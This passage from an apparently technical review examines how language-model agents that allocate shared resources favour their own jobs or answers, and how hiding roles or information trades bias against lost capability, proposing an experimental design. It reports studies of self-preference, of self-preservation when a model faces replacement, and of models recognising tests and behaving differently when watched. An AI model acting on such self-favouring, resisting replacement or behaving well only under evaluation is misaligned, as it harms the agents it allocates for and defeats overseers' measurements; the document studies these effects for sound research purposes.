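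An agent that switches to its peer's answer can make a harmful switch, from right to wrong, or a helpful one, from wrong to right. On the medical questions, anonymity made Qwen-32B's harmful switches 64.3% less frequent and its helpful ones 14.9% less frequent. This improves its answers overall unless helpful switches had been more than about 4.3 times as frequent as harmful ones. That ratio is unlikely if the agents are copies, because each is then equally likely to be the one that was right, and Qwen-32B switched in 80% of all disagreements. The majority vote may not improve by the same amount, because some of the corrected answers would have lost the vote anyway.

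### Disguising authorship

Hiding the author's name reduces self-favouring only if the model can't recognise its own work without it. Mahbub and Feng (2025), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, studied models that judged pairs of answers to questions about long passages. In each pair one answer was right and the other wrong, and in some pairs the judge had written one of them. Although the answers carried no names, judges were more likely to vote for a wrong answer when they recognised it as their own, with a correlation of 0.63 between recognition and voting.

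In the first disguise, another model replaced two words in the judge's own answer with synonyms. Judges then recognised their own answers less often and judged more accurately on questions they had got wrong themselves. Mistral Small's accuracy on these questions rose from 27% to 34%, and GLM-4.5-Air's from 61% to 64%. The swaps do not seem to have worked by making the answers worse, since the same judges reacted much less to them when both answers came from other models, and human raters found the original and altered versions equally good.

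Mahbub and Feng then tried to remove the differences in style by having the judge rewrite the competing answer in its own words, but self-preference increased. With both answers in the same style, the judge chose the one it agreed with, which was usually the one it had written. To separate style from belief, Mahbub and Feng swapped the explanations attached to the two answers. The three stronger models became more willing to pick a correct answer they had originally rejected when it came with their own explanation, while the two weaker models became less willing.

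The disguise had a small effect on overall accuracy, including questions where the judge's own answer was right. Six of nine judges improved, by as much as 5.4 points, and three got worse. DeepSeek-V3 lost the most, at 2.8 points. It is a strong model whose answers were better than its rivals' 66% of the time, so "I wrote this one" was real evidence that an answer was right. DeepSeek overused that evidence, claiming to be better 73% of the time, but taking some of it away still did harm. In the GPU-hours model, role masking was free because the list of needs contained everything relevant. When authorship predicts quality and nothing else in the prompt fully replaces it, masking has a capability cost. (The performance lost by hiding details of the task itself is a separate matter, which the next section covers.)

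### How a hidden role leaks

Mahbub and Feng's judges saw only the text, but some still recognised their own answers fairly well. Kimi K2 was right 67% of the time and gpt-oss-20b 76%, though other models were right less than half the time. The two-word swap lowered the two higher figures only to 66% and 73%. If the GPU coordinator could identify its own job with 76% reliability, and weighted its guess by that reliability, masking would still beat full withholding at a bias of 30 hours, where the break-even point was about 83%. A coordinator that treated its guess as certain would do as much damage as one with no mask. The comparison is rough because recognising one's own prose may be easier or harder than recognising a job from its memory requirement.

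Memory can also reveal identity. When Chen hid the group labels but left the agents' handles, such as A3 or A7, models with a record of the earlier rounds went on favouring their own group, because they could use the record to match handles to groups. When Chen also gave the candidates new handles, favouritism fell to about zero on 14 of 15 models. In Claude Haiku 4.5, it fell from 6.6 points to 0.1. But new handles made hardly any difference on most models if the group label was still visible. Since either clue was enough by itself, a designer has to hide both.

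Giving each job a new name would address the kind of memory that Chen tested, but the GPU coordinator could still find clues in the job descriptions. Rewriting all the descriptions in a common style might hide the coordinator's own prose. But if the coordinator then favoured the project it believed in, the rewriting could make matters worse, as it did for Mahbub and Feng.

### Self-preference or hard questions?

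A judge may vote for its own wrong answer because it misread the passage, not because it favours itself. A judge that misreads a passage when answering will probably misread it again when judging, and would then choose the same wrong answer whoever wrote it. Mahbub and Feng's test is open to this objection because it uses only questions that the judge got wrong. A high error rate on these questions partly reflects how hard the judge finds them. Self-preference should be measured as how much more often the judge votes for its own wrong answers than for another model's wrong answers on equally hard questions.

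Before the synonym swap, Mistral Small voted for its own wrong answer in 73% of such cases, Kimi K2 in 71%, gpt-oss-20b in 72% and GLM-4.5-Air in 39%. Replacing two words with synonyms lowered these figures by only 3 to 7 points. Since the swap doesn't help a judge understand the passage, this drop is the part of the figure that can most safely be attributed to self-recognition. The true effect is probably larger, because the judges could still often recognise their answers, but most of the original figure could be honest error. Lehr and colleagues cite earlier work in which models still favoured their own judgements after researchers had accounted for the quality of the answers.

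The objection doesn't apply to experiments that change only the identity, because the task is equally hard in each condition. Migliarini and colleagues gave both roles the same scores, Lehr and colleagues had the same model rate the same products under different names, and Betley and colleagues attached random labels to answers from a single model.

Masking also can't correct honest errors. Suppose the GPU coordinator overrates simulations in general and would give them too many hours whoever owned them. That isn't self-favouring by the definition used here, and hiding the coordinator's role won't change the split. Even if its role caused the error, because working on simulations all day led it to overrate them, hiding the role at the moment of decision won't undo that.

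## Experiments on language models: how much performance is lost when information is hidden

Researchers who have hidden task information from language models mostly did it for other reasons, such as making agents cheaper to run or finding out why teams of agents fail. Hardly any of their agents divided a scarce resource among claimants, so the results indicate only by analogy how much capability an allocator would lose. But in most of the experiments the agents had nothing to gain from a worse answer, so there was no self-favouring for the hiding to reduce, and any fall in performance was a loss of capability.

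### Agents that can't see their budget

In *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied agents with a limited budget, a constraint that an allocating agent would often face. The agents answered difficult questions by searching the web and opening pages, with a limit on how often they could use each tool. The standard agent did not see a running count of its remaining calls.

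On BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 questions that require persistent searching, an agent running on Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 13.77 searches per question with a limit of 30 and 14.24 with a limit of 100. It usually stopped before reaching the limit, either because it judged its answer good enough or because it was stuck. It used all 30 searches on only 9.24% of the questions. Because the agent couldn't see the limit, raising it could make no difference on the rest.

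Liu and colleagues then added a tracker that shows the agent how many calls it has used and how many remain after every tool response. They tested three models on three question sets, and with a limit of 100, the tracker raised accuracy by 1.0 to 2.6 percentage points. Those gains are similar in size to the variation between repeated runs, but accuracy rose in all nine comparisons. With the tracker and only 10 calls per tool, the agent answered 12.8% of the BrowseComp questions correctly, about as many as the standard agent with 100 calls (12.6%).

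The tracker helped much more in programming. On 500 tasks that each involve fixing a reported problem in a real software project, Gemini 3 Flash solved 36.8% within 50 calls without the tracker and 55.4% with it, although it used about 46 calls on average either way. Showing the model its limit helped slightly more than raising the limit to 60 without the tracker, which let it solve 53.2%. With a limit of 70, the tracker's gain shrank to 7 percentage points.

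The web searcher mostly stopped well short of its limit, while the programming agent must often have run into its own. A hidden limit does the most harm when the agent runs into it, perhaps with a repair half finished. The GPU coordinator loses little by not knowing its deadline if the deadline is weeks away.

But the tracker gives advice as well as a number. It begins with guidance on how to use the budget at different levels, and each update includes an instruction to make the best use of what is available. In a simulated customer-service test, the standard agent resolved 59.0% of cases whether the limit was 30 or 50 calls. It used fewer than 7 calls on average in both, so the limit can hardly have mattered, yet adding the tracker raised the share by 2.4 and 4.2 points. Some of the gain probably came from the advice, so the 18.6 points in the programming test may overstate the effect of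 hiding the number.

An agent can also see its budget and still use it poorly. On BrowseComp, the tracker alone raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 12.6% to 14.6%. Adding steps in which the agent planned around its remaining calls and checked its answers raised the score to 18.7%, and having the agent spend leftover calls on new attempts raised it to 24.6%.

### Estimating what a task will still need

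An agent can make little use of knowing its remaining budget unless it also knows roughly how much more its task will take. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked five leading models for this estimate. They recorded a model doing a task without any budget limit. For each turn, they then showed the same model the record up to that point, along with the total used so far, and asked it to give a range for how much more it would use or say that the task was impossible. They could check every answer against what the model had gone on to use.

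The tasks were solving a box-pushing puzzle, answering questions by searching, fixing software, and running a simulated warehouse. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best result, on the warehouse task, where 50.2% of its estimated ranges contained the true figure. The model that completed the most tasks didn't always estimate their cost most accurately. In the search test, Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest success rate (75.8%), but only 23.1% of its ranges contained the true cost, compared with 36.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

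On all four tasks, all five models underestimated the budget they still needed more often than they overestimated it. In runs that later failed, they still called the task feasible more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget. The estimates were still somewhat useful. Stopping each run the first time the model called the task impossible would have saved 28% to 64% of the tokens spent on failed runs and lowered the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points.

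In the GPU-hours model, a coordinator that could see its own needs knew them exactly. A real coordinator would probably underestimate them, which makes the first-hand knowledge lost through role masking less valuable. An underestimate can also hide a bias. If the coordinator underestimates its job by 10 hours and then pads the figure by 10, it asks for the right amount by accident. Masking its role while keeping its low estimate on the list would remove the padding and leave the job 10 hours short.

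Sometimes a simple calculation can replace the agent's estimate. In the warehouse test, Lin and colleagues compared the models with a formula that assumes spending will continue at its average rate so far. The models were mostly better at predicting their storage use, especially early in a run, but the formula often predicted costs about as well as they did. An allocator that has the spending records might therefore lose little if it doesn't see an agent's own cost forecast.

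Outside benchmarks, agents also lose track of resources. In *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), twenty researchers spent two weeks testing, and often trying to break, agents that had email accounts, persistent memory and free use of their own virtual machines. The failures they document include agents stuck in loops and uncontrolled use of resources. Shapira and colleagues conclude that the agents lacked the model of themselves needed to recognise reliably when a task was beyond them or when to hand it back to their owner. This exploratory study shows that such failures happen, but not how often, or how much showing the agents their remaining resources would have helped.

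### Two agents writing one program

Missing information can do extra damage when agents divide a task, because their parts have to fit together. *The Specification Gap* (Chacón Sartori, 2026) tested this by having Claude Sonnet 4 write 51 Python classes, which are sets of functions that work on the same stored data. In some runs, one agent wrote the whole class. In others, two agents each wrote half of the functions without communicating, and a script pasted the halves together. If one half stores customers in a list and the other is written for a dictionary, the class fails even though each half makes sense by itself.

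Chacón Sartori made such clashes likely by telling one agent to use lists and the other dictionaries. The description of the class ranged from full documentation with examples to bare function names. With full documentation, the single agent's code passed 88.6% of tests and the pair's passed 58.2%. With only function names, those rates fell to 55.8% and 24.6%.

The pair had a double disadvantage in that comparison, because only the single agent could see the constructor. A second experiment, with 50 tasks, separated the effect of hiding the constructor from the effect of dividing the work. These are the shares of tests passed, averaged over all levels of description:

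| | Constructor visible | Constructor hidden | Points lost by hiding it |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 72.3% | 61.1% | 11.2 |
| Two agents | 56.6% | 41.2% | 15.3 |
| Points lost by dividing the work | 15.7 | 19.8 | |

(Some differences are 0.1 off because of rounding.)

The single agent's 11.2-point drop is close to a pure measure of lost capability, since that agent had nobody to coordinate with and nothing to gain. The pair lost more, probably because the constructor had also told both agents which kind of storage to use. Dividing the work lowered performance by 15.7 points even when both agents could see the constructor and were told to preserve it. The opposing instructions about lists and dictionaries contributed to that drop, so agents with similar habits might lose less.

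Hiding the constructor did less harm when other information overlapped with what it provided. It lowered the single agent's performance by 7.3 points with full documentation and by 11.7 with only function names. Removing the documentation alone lowered performance by 31.9 points, and removing both lowered it by 43.6, more than the sum of the two separate losses.

An allocator might similarly manage without a job's exact size if it can still read a description of what the job does, but that description could also leak the job's role.

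Chacón Sartori also tested whether a third agent could repair the damage afterwards. Two agents wrote their halves from bare function names, and the third merged them. When the third agent also had only the bare names, its version passed 52.7% of the tests. When it had the full documentation, it passed 88.9%, about the same as a single agent that had everything from the start (88.3%). Adding an automatic report that listed conflicts between the halves, but not which half was right, left the 52.7% score unchanged and lowered the 88.9% score to 82.3%.

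The merging agent may have rewritten much of the class, since the documentation contained nearly everything it needed to write one. The equivalent in the GPU case would be a fully informed third agent that can overrule the coordinator. If that agent has no stake, it might as well make the split itself.

### Facts that are missing and facts that go unused

*SILO-BENCH* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) splits the data for each problem among 2 to 100 agents, which can send each other any of the information they hold before answering. The results therefore show how well agents collect and combine information, not what happens when they cannot get some of it.

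Liu and colleagues compare a team's success rate with that of one agent that has all the data:

relative coordination cost = 1 − (team's success rate ÷ single agent's success rate).

With two agents running OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, the performance loss was 15.2% on problems such as finding the largest number, where one agent can collect the others' results. The loss was 48.8% on problems such as sorting, where each part of the answer may depend on every agent's data. With 50 agents, the losses rose to 45.9% and 100%, respectively.

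The total amount of data grew with team size, so the single agent also did worse on the larger problems. With 100 agents, the success rate on the easiest problems fell by half, from 20% to 10%. With two agents, it fell from 96.7% to 82%, a much smaller relative loss but a larger drop in percentage points.

To find out why teams failed, Liu and colleagues analysed the logs of about 300 runs. In 37.2% of them, agents answered before they had gathered enough information. One agent in a team of 100 submitted the answer 208 after contacting only 28 agents, when the right answer was 114. In 28.6% of runs, agents had received all the data and still calculated the wrong answer. (A run could fail in more than one way.)

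These failures need different remedies. Showing an agent a fact may help if it lacks that fact, but not if it already has the fact and doesn't use it. In the second case, hiding the fact wouldn't reduce performance either. In *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?*, Chu and Shen (2026) separated the two cases by using problems small enough that they could calculate the best possible prediction.

One of their problems has this structure. Suppose two jobs can share a machine only if they use the same version of some software, and there are two equally common versions. Each owner knows only its own job's version. If each owner reports only the probability that the jobs match, both will report 50% whatever version they have. These reports are accurate but don't help determine whether the jobs match, which the owners could settle by telling each other their versions.

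Chu and Shen measure what such reports leave out as

Δ = H(*Y* | *S*, *P*) − H(*Y* | *S*, *U*).

H is entropy, the remaining uncertainty about the outcome *Y*. *S* is what everybody knows, *P* is the set of reported probabilities, and *U* is the private facts behind them. In the software example, the reports leave one bit of uncertainty and the facts leave none, so Δ is one bit.

Agents can also report probabilities without losing information. Suppose a machine is as likely to be faulty as not, and three agents each read a separate sensor that is right 70% of the time. Two report a 70% chance of a fault and one reports 30%. Multiplying the odds gives 7/3 × 7/3 × 3/7 = 7/3, or a 70% chance, the same as someone who saw all three readings would calculate. This works because the sensors' errors are independent.

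In a more detailed version of the matching problem, one agent knew what a customer had ordered and another knew the product's specifications. Combining their probabilities gave the right prediction in 44 of 60 cases, while a model that received the specifications themselves was right in all 60. The two Qwen models in the test had reported their own probabilities exactly, so all of their performance loss came from information that a probability leaves out.

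In nine more settings, the larger Qwen model's loss stayed within 0.03 bits of the calculated Δ. For a problem this simple, a designer could calculate before running any model how much capability would be lost by replacing facts with a summary.

Chu and Shen also found that a model sometimes failed to use information it had received. One agent held a table of 1,024 entries and another knew which entry mattered. The whole table fitted into the message in a compact code, yet the Qwen 27B model that read it gave the right answer in only 22 of 25 cases. With eight times as much room to reason, it got all 25 right. It also got all 25 right when the agents first established which entry mattered and sent only that one, using a quarter of the message allowance.

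A coordinator with a long list of jobs in its prompt might overlook a deadline in the same way. Leaving out irrelevant facts could then improve the split. Blackwell's theorem doesn't rule this out, because it applies only to a reader who makes no such mistakes.

Chu and Shen cite a larger benchmark, HiddenBench, in which groups of agents that each held part of the information reached the right decision 30.1% of the time. A single agent with all the information did so 80.7% of the time. The gap of about 50 points may reflect both facts that nobody passed on and facts that the group heard but ignored, so it is a poor guide to how much hiding the facts would reduce performance.

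### Personas and payoffs

The largest effects come from an experiment whose agents did have conflicting interests. In *When Identity Overrides Incentives* (Manoranjan and Gaikwad, 2026), language models played an industrialist, a government, an environmental activist and a citizen in 53 policy scenarios. Each player chose between two actions, such as polluting or producing cleanly. The experiment varied whether the prompt included a persona, which was a short description of the player's identity and motives, and whether it included a table of payoffs for all 16 combinations of actions.

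Manoranjan and Gaikwad measured how often the four choices formed a Nash equilibrium, a combination in which no player could do better by changing only its own choice. In 41 scenarios, it was an equilibrium for everybody to protect the environment. In the other 12, it was an equilibrium for everybody to do the opposite, which benefits individuals but harms the group. Without personas, the players reached equilibrium at these rates:

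| Model | Pro-environment scenarios, payoffs hidden | Pro-environment scenarios, payoffs shown | Harmful scenarios, payoffs hidden | Harmful scenarios, payoffs shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-32B | 96.1% | 16.6% | About 0% | 90% |
| Qwen-7B | 95.6% | 52.7% | About 0% | 65% |
| Mistral-7B | 98.0% | 50.2% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama-8B | 97.6% | 93.2% | 0% | 0% |

Since there were no personas in either condition, Qwen-32B's fall from 96.1% to 16.6% came from showing the payoffs. When the payoffs were hidden, the models seem to have chosen the green actions almost everywhere, which is the equilibrium in the first kind of scenario but not in the second. When shown the payoffs, Qwen-32B chose those actions less often, even where the payoffs favoured them. Perhaps seeing payoffs made the model act more selfishly whatever the numbers were, or perhaps it couldn't work through a table of 64 numbers,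 which Manoranjan and Gaikwad acknowledge may be demanding.

The change in individual behaviour was probably smaller than the change in these rates, because one player can break an equilibrium. If the four players chose independently and each had the same chance of picking the green action, that chance would only have to fall from 99% to 64% to produce the fall from 96.1% to 16.6%.

Personas made the payoffs nearly irrelevant in the harmful scenarios. With personas in the prompt, every model stayed at or near zero, even when it could see the whole payoff table.

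A higher equilibrium rate isn't necessarily better for the group. Manoranjan and Gaikwad use the rate to check whether behaviour follows the incentives, not as a goal. In the harmful scenarios, Qwen-32B's 90% equilibrium rate means the players nearly always ended up with the collectively harmful outcome, so hiding the payoffs probably left them better off. In the pro-environment scenarios, the equilibrium is also the socially better outcome, so the fall to 16.6% probably did reduce welfare.

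Removing the persona also didn't hide the role. The players kept labels such as "Industrialist" in every condition, and a model can guess an industrialist's motives from that word alone. The experiment changed how fully the prompt described a role the player already knew, so it doesn't estimate how much capability is lost when the role is masked.

### Losses by kind of information

The table below compares the main results. The last two rows show equilibrium rates, and the others show the share of tasks, tests or questions that the models got right.

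| Information hidden | Task | With the information | Without it | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calls remaining, limit of 100 | Web questions | 14.6% | 12.6% | −2.0 |
| Calls remaining, limit of 70 | Fixing software | 70.0% | 63.0% | −7.0 |
| Calls remaining, limit of 50 | Fixing software | 55.4% | 36.8% | −18.6 |
| Constructor | Writing a class, one agent | 72.3% | 61.1% | −11.2 |
| Constructor | Writing a class, two agents | 56.6% | 41.2% | −15.3 |
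| Documentation | Writing a class, one agent | 88.6% | 55.8% | −32.8 |
| Facts behind a probability | Matching a product to an order | 100% | 73.3% | −26.7 |
| Payoffs | Harmful scenarios, Qwen-32B | 90% | About 0% | About −90 |
| Payoffs | Pro-environment scenarios, Qwen-32B | 16.6% | 96.1% | +79.5 |

The tasks and models differ too much for a strict ranking of the losses, and many of the models are small or date from 2025. Still, apart from the payoff games, the largest losses came from hiding what the work required. This information is the closest equivalent to a claimant's needs, which full withholding would hide. Hiding a constraint lowered performance by 2 to 19 points, depending partly on how often the agent encountered it.

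Hiding identity seems to reduce performance less, judging by the earlier tests of disguised answers and anonymous debate. That fits the GPU-hours model, where role masking did not reduce performance, although neither of those tests involved an allocation.

The amount of detail a designer hides is a poor guide to how much performance is lost. When job lengths are unknown, a ranking can be all the information a deterministic scheduler is able to use. In the matching problem, a figure of 50% can be perfectly accurate and still omit everything needed. To estimate the loss, a designer has to ask whether the hidden facts would change the decision and whether the rest of the prompt already implies them.

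The effect of withholding information can also depend on the model. Hiding a fact doesn't hurt the performance of a model that would have overlooked it, but it may hurt a model that reasons for longer, as Qwen 27B did when it found the last three entries in the table. A designer who finds no loss with one model should test again before switching to a better one.

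## How to measure the loss and the bias in one experiment

The experiments on self-favouring and those on hidden information used different tasks and mostly different models, so we can't subtract one result from the other. The design proposed below would measure the loss and the bias on the same allocation task. It combines existing methods but is not an established test.

### Four scores and three differences

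The experimenter needs a set of cases like the GPU-hours one, and a score *V* for how well all the jobs in a case turn out. One version of the allocator, S, has a stake because it owns one of the jobs. The other version, N, runs on the same model but has no job in the queue, so it is a disinterested allocator. Each version decides every case twice in separate sessions, once with full information and once with some of it withheld (*w*). Three differences between the average scores matter:

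- bias loss, *B* = *V*(N, full) − *V*(S, full)
- capability cost, *C* = *V*(N, full) − *V*(N, *w*)
- remaining bias, *R* = *V*(N, *w*) − *V*(S, *w*)

With full information, S scores *V*(N, full) − *B*. With information withheld, it scores *V*(N, full) − *C* − *R*. Subtracting the first from the second gives the net gain from withholding:

*V*(S, *w*) − *V*(S, full) = *B* − *C* − *R*.

Here are some invented scores, for which *B* is 90 − 82 = 8:

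| What the allocator sees | N scores | S scores | *C* | *R* | Net gain for S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 90 | 82 | | | |
| Needs but not roles (role masking) | 89 | 87 | 1 | 2 | 8 − 1 − 2 = +5 |
| Neither (full withholding) | 75 | 75 | 15 | 0 | 8 − 15 − 0 = −7 |

Full withholding removes all the bias in this example and still makes things worse. Role masking leaves some bias but costs N only one point. (N has no role to hide, so masking just removes the owners' names from its prompt. It can still lose a little if the names said something about the jobs.)

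S's two scores are enough to calculate the net gain, but N's scores help explain it. Suppose masking had raised S only from 82 to 83. If N scored 84 with the same mask, the capability cost would be 6 and the remaining bias 1, so the masked prompt probably left out something useful. If N still scored 90, the capability cost would be 0 and the remaining bias 7, and the designer should look for leakage. Handing the decision to N instead would gain *B*, not counting the expense of the extra agent. In the table, that is 8 points, compared with 5 from masking.

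The closest existing design is Chacón Sartori's experiment, in which one or two agents wrote a program with the constructor visible or hidden. If the single agent stands in for N and the pair for S, then *B* = 72.3 − 56.6 = 15.7, *C* = 72.3 − 61.1 = 11.2 and *R* = 61.1 − 41.2 = 19.9. The net effect of hiding the constructor from the pair is 15.7 − 11.2 − 19.9 = −15.4, which matches the fall from 56.6 to 41.2. But neither agent had a stake, so *B* and *R* here measure poor coordination. Hiding the constructor made coordination worse, so *R* is larger than *B*, whereas withholding stake information is meant to make *R* smaller.

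### Scoring the work instead of the split

Using the scores doesn't require assuming that N's split is right. If the model overrates simulations whether or not it owns them, N and S lose points for the same reason, and the error largely cancels out of *B*, as it should. Measuring how far S's split is from a neutral one would require deciding what a neutral split is, and people disagree about that.

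Somebody still has to decide how much weight each job's result gets in *V*, and should do so before seeing any splits. If the job owners disagree, the experimenter can calculate the net gain under each owner's weights. The disagreement matters for the decision only if the sign of the net gain depends on whose weights are used.

Running both jobs in full for every split would take a lot of compute. *R³-Bench* (2026) suggests a way to use less. It gives a model six problems and one shared budget, then also runs the model on each problem separately and uses those runs to work out what an equal split or the best split could have achieved. For the GPU-hours, one could run each job with 10 hours, 20 hours and so on, then look up the approximate score of any split. This would also show how far N is from the best possible score.

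A role-swap test can detect the bias even without an agreed score. Suppose the coordinator gives job A 50 hours when it owns A and 30 hours when it owns B. If the bias is equally strong in both roles, it is 10 hours, and calculating this doesn't require knowing the ideal share. But the test can't show whether those 10 hours made the results much worse. It also can't measure capability cost. An allocator may split the hours differently when it can't see the needs, but without a score we can't tell whether the new split is worse.

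### Bias rate and bias loss

A role-swap test on either-or choices measures the bias rate, which is the share of cases where the model changes its answer to suit its role. The bias rate can be high even when the loss is small, if the model favours itself mainly when the options are nearly equal.

Two hypothetical allocators each choose between two options in 100 cases. The first changes its answer between the two roles in 60 cases, but the options in those cases differ by only 1 point. Each change means it picked the worse option in one of the roles, so it loses half a point per changed case on average. Its bias loss over all 100 cases is 60 × 0.5 / 100 = 0.3 points per decision. The second allocator changes its answer in only 5 cases, but the options there differ by 40 points, so its bias loss is 5 × 20 / 100 = 1 point per decision. That is more than three times the first allocator's bias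 loss, even though the second's bias rate is only a twelfth as high.

Suppose withholding information would remove all the bias from either allocator but lose half a point per decision through reduced capability. On balance, the first allocator would do 0.2 points worse per decision and the second 0.5 points better. A designer who went by the bias rate would withhold information from the first.

The upgrade test by Migliarini and colleagues shows that a high rate of bias can go with a small loss. The new system's benchmark scores were 1.96 points higher on average. If only those scores mattered, a model that favoured itself in every scenario would lose an average of only 0.98 points per decision. The bias rate is still a useful warning, because the same tendency could do more damage where the options differ more.

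Measuring the bias in hours has a similar weakness, because the harm from losing two hours depends on the job.

### A stake that the model responds to

If N and S get the same score, the model may be impartial, or it may not care about the hours. Betley and colleagues make the same point about their own tests, where a model with no measured bias may have no preference between the outcomes.

*Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models respond to stakes that include computing power. Nine models chose between a guaranteed number of game tokens and a gamble with even odds. The experimenters then told the models that their final token count would determine a consequence, such as how many extra GPU cores they would receive. All the models except GPT-5.6 Sol responded to at least one consequence, nearly always by becoming more cautious. Claude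 Opus 5 responded to GPU cores whether they were for itself or for another AI. Gemini 3.8 Flash responded only to money for a person.

An experiment that offered Gemini extra GPU cores could therefore find no bias in a model that would favour a paying user. The stake should match the one in deployment. For the coordinator, this means simulations that its user wants. (A model that gambles more cautiously for GPU cores has at least taken notice of them, but it might not take them from another agent.)

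Asking a model what it prefers is a poor substitute for this kind of test. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, had seven models choose between pairs of outcomes, such as which policy to adopt, and worked out a consistent ranking for each model. The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts and other texts for a competition in which a sponsor would fund a given outcome if the text won. Texts written for an outcome high in the model's ranking beat those written for a low one in 51.2% of comparisons, indistinguishable from chance. Adding a plain instruction to try hard produced the better text 76.8% of the time, so the judges could detect extra effort.

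Dividing GPU-hours is a choice, so stated preferences may predict it better than they predict the quality of an essay. In an exploratory experiment, Betley and colleagues found that models put more effort into completing a money transfer when they favoured the recipient. An allocation experiment needs its own version of the instruction to try hard. For this, the experimenter can add a third allocator and tell it to get as many hours as possible for its own job. If the team's score doesn't fall with this allocator, the experimenter can't use these cases to detect bias, perhaps because both jobs have more hours than they need.

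A model might also respond to a stake by imitating a person who has one. *Artificial Effort* (2026) separately varies an offer of pay for each correct answer and a request to simulate human behaviour, and compares the results with a prompt that has neither. The same design would show whether an allocator's self-favouring depends on being asked to act like a person.

### Changing nothing except the stake

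*B* measures the effect of the stake only if N and S otherwise get the same prompt. Migliarini and colleagues' experiment doesn't meet this condition, because the neutral arbiter had no system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a user's message), while the deployed system had a role and its own scores in the system prompt. Some of the questions were also more loaded than others. For example, the deployed system was asked, "Should we fight to retain it?"

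Small changes in presentation can matter as much as the stake. In Mikaelson and colleagues' token game, Claude Opus 5 switched from the gamble to the sure amount 1.10 tokens earlier when playing for a person than when playing for itself. But showing the model all the sure amounts together instead of one at a time could move the switching point by 1.46 tokens. GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash did not react to this change, so a format that is harmless for one model may distort the result for another. Mikaelson and colleagues also tested four recent models on 37 rewordings of the prompt and 31 added sentences that shouldn't affect a settled preference.

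For the GPU-hours, the prompts for S and N could differ by only one sentence. With full information, S reads "You own job A and agent 2 owns job B", while N reads "Agent 1 owns job A and agent 2 owns job B". Under role masking, S reads "You own one of these jobs and will learn which after you decide", while N reads that two other agents own the jobs. S should own job A in half the runs and job B in the other half, so that any preference for the first job on the list cancels out.

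Betley and colleagues cancelled a different distortion in the same way. They asked models for estimates such as the number of spots on all living giraffes. In one version, the user promised to donate to a good cause if the estimate was above a threshold and to a bad cause otherwise. In the other version, the causes were swapped but the threshold stayed the same. Seeing the number 30 million may pull an estimate towards 30 million, but it does so in both versions. They measured bias as

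2 × (share of estimates that trigger the good donation − ½),

which is 0 for a model that ignores the bet and 1 for a model that always triggers the good donation. The highest values were about 0.8, for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

First-hand knowledge is harder to match. If S has watched its simulations run and N hasn't, S may make better splits despite its bias, which would make *B* too small or even negative. N should therefore get the same logs as S. If the knowledge can't be written down, *B* measures the combined effect of the stake and the first-hand knowledge.

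### Asking the masked model to guess its role

When *R* is large under role masking, the obvious explanation is leakage. The experimenter can check by copying the conversation after the split and asking the model in the copy which job it thinks is its own and how sure it is. With two jobs, random guessing would be right half the time, so about 60 correct answers in 100 cases would be enough to suggest a leak.

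The experimenter should ask the question after the split, because asking earlier would draw attention to the role. The experimenter should also record confident wrong guesses, since in the GPU-hours model they did as much damage as right ones.

A model may fail to name its role because of how the question is worded. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) found a similar problem when asking models whether a transcript came from a test or from real use. Questions that worked well with one model could do little better than chance with another. Li and colleagues therefore tried 20 questions on a fifth of the transcripts and chose the best set of up to five for each model. An experimenter could choose role questions the same way, then use them on new cases.

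Their results also suggest that rewriting the end of a conversation won't reliably hide which model wrote it. When they replaced up to nine of the last messages in a transcript with another model's, the model family that had written the original still affected how test-like the transcript seemed. If the coordinator's earlier messages carry similar traces, replacing its last few messages may not hide its role.

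Whether or not the model guesses correctly, its answer doesn't prove whether it used its role in the split. The guesses are most useful alongside *R*. If the model names its role in 80% of cases but *R* is close to zero, the leak is doing little harm so far.

### Models that recognise a test

The allocator may behave better if it notices that it is in an experiment. Li and colleagues tested how well 12 models could tell test transcripts from real ones. The models' AUROC scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, where 0.5 is random guessing and 1 is perfect separation.

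If a model doesn't mention that it is being tested, that is weak evidence that it hasn't recognised the test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) studied six models and found that a simple classifier could distinguish test prompts from deployment prompts using the internal activity of any one of them.

It is less clear how much recognition changes behaviour. Telling models that they were in an evaluation reduced the bias in the giraffe-type questions on average. Migliarini and colleagues added a similar sentence to the upgrade test, and the self-preservation rate of the reasoning version of Qwen3-30B fell from 33.2% to 19.7%. But the standard deviation of that model's rate across identical runs was 14.9 points, so the fall could be due to chance. The non-reasoning version's rate rose slightly. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026)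 cites a study by Knecht and colleagues in which reasoning models' remarks about being tested had little effect on their behaviour.

Recognition harms the proposed design most if it is more common in some conditions than in others. A prompt in which the allocator openly owns one of the jobs looks more like a test of its character than a prompt without owners does. *Propensity Inference* (2026) checks for this kind of effect by estimating whether Claude models mention being tested more or less often after a single change to a scenario, such as adding a threat to the AI.

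Suppose S suspects a test only when it can see its role, and therefore scores 86 instead of 82. The measured bias loss falls from 8 points to 4, and the measured net gain from masking falls from 5 points to 1, although masking would gain 5 points in real use. The experimenter can reduce this risk by taking cases from real job queues, and should measure how often the model recognises the test in each of the four conditions.

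### How many cases and runs

A language model can give different answers to the same prompt, and some cases are harder than others. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) separates these two sources of noise. Repeating each case and averaging the results reduces the noise from varying answers. Giving both allocators the same cases reduces the noise from case difficulty, because a hard case then lowers both scores.

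In Wang's example, a coding test has 164 questions and the models get about half of them right. If the comparison ignores which questions each model got right, two models must differ by about 11 percentage points for the difference to be statistically significant. Comparing them question by question lowers the required difference to 8 points, and also averaging over repeated answers lowers it to between 2 and 4.

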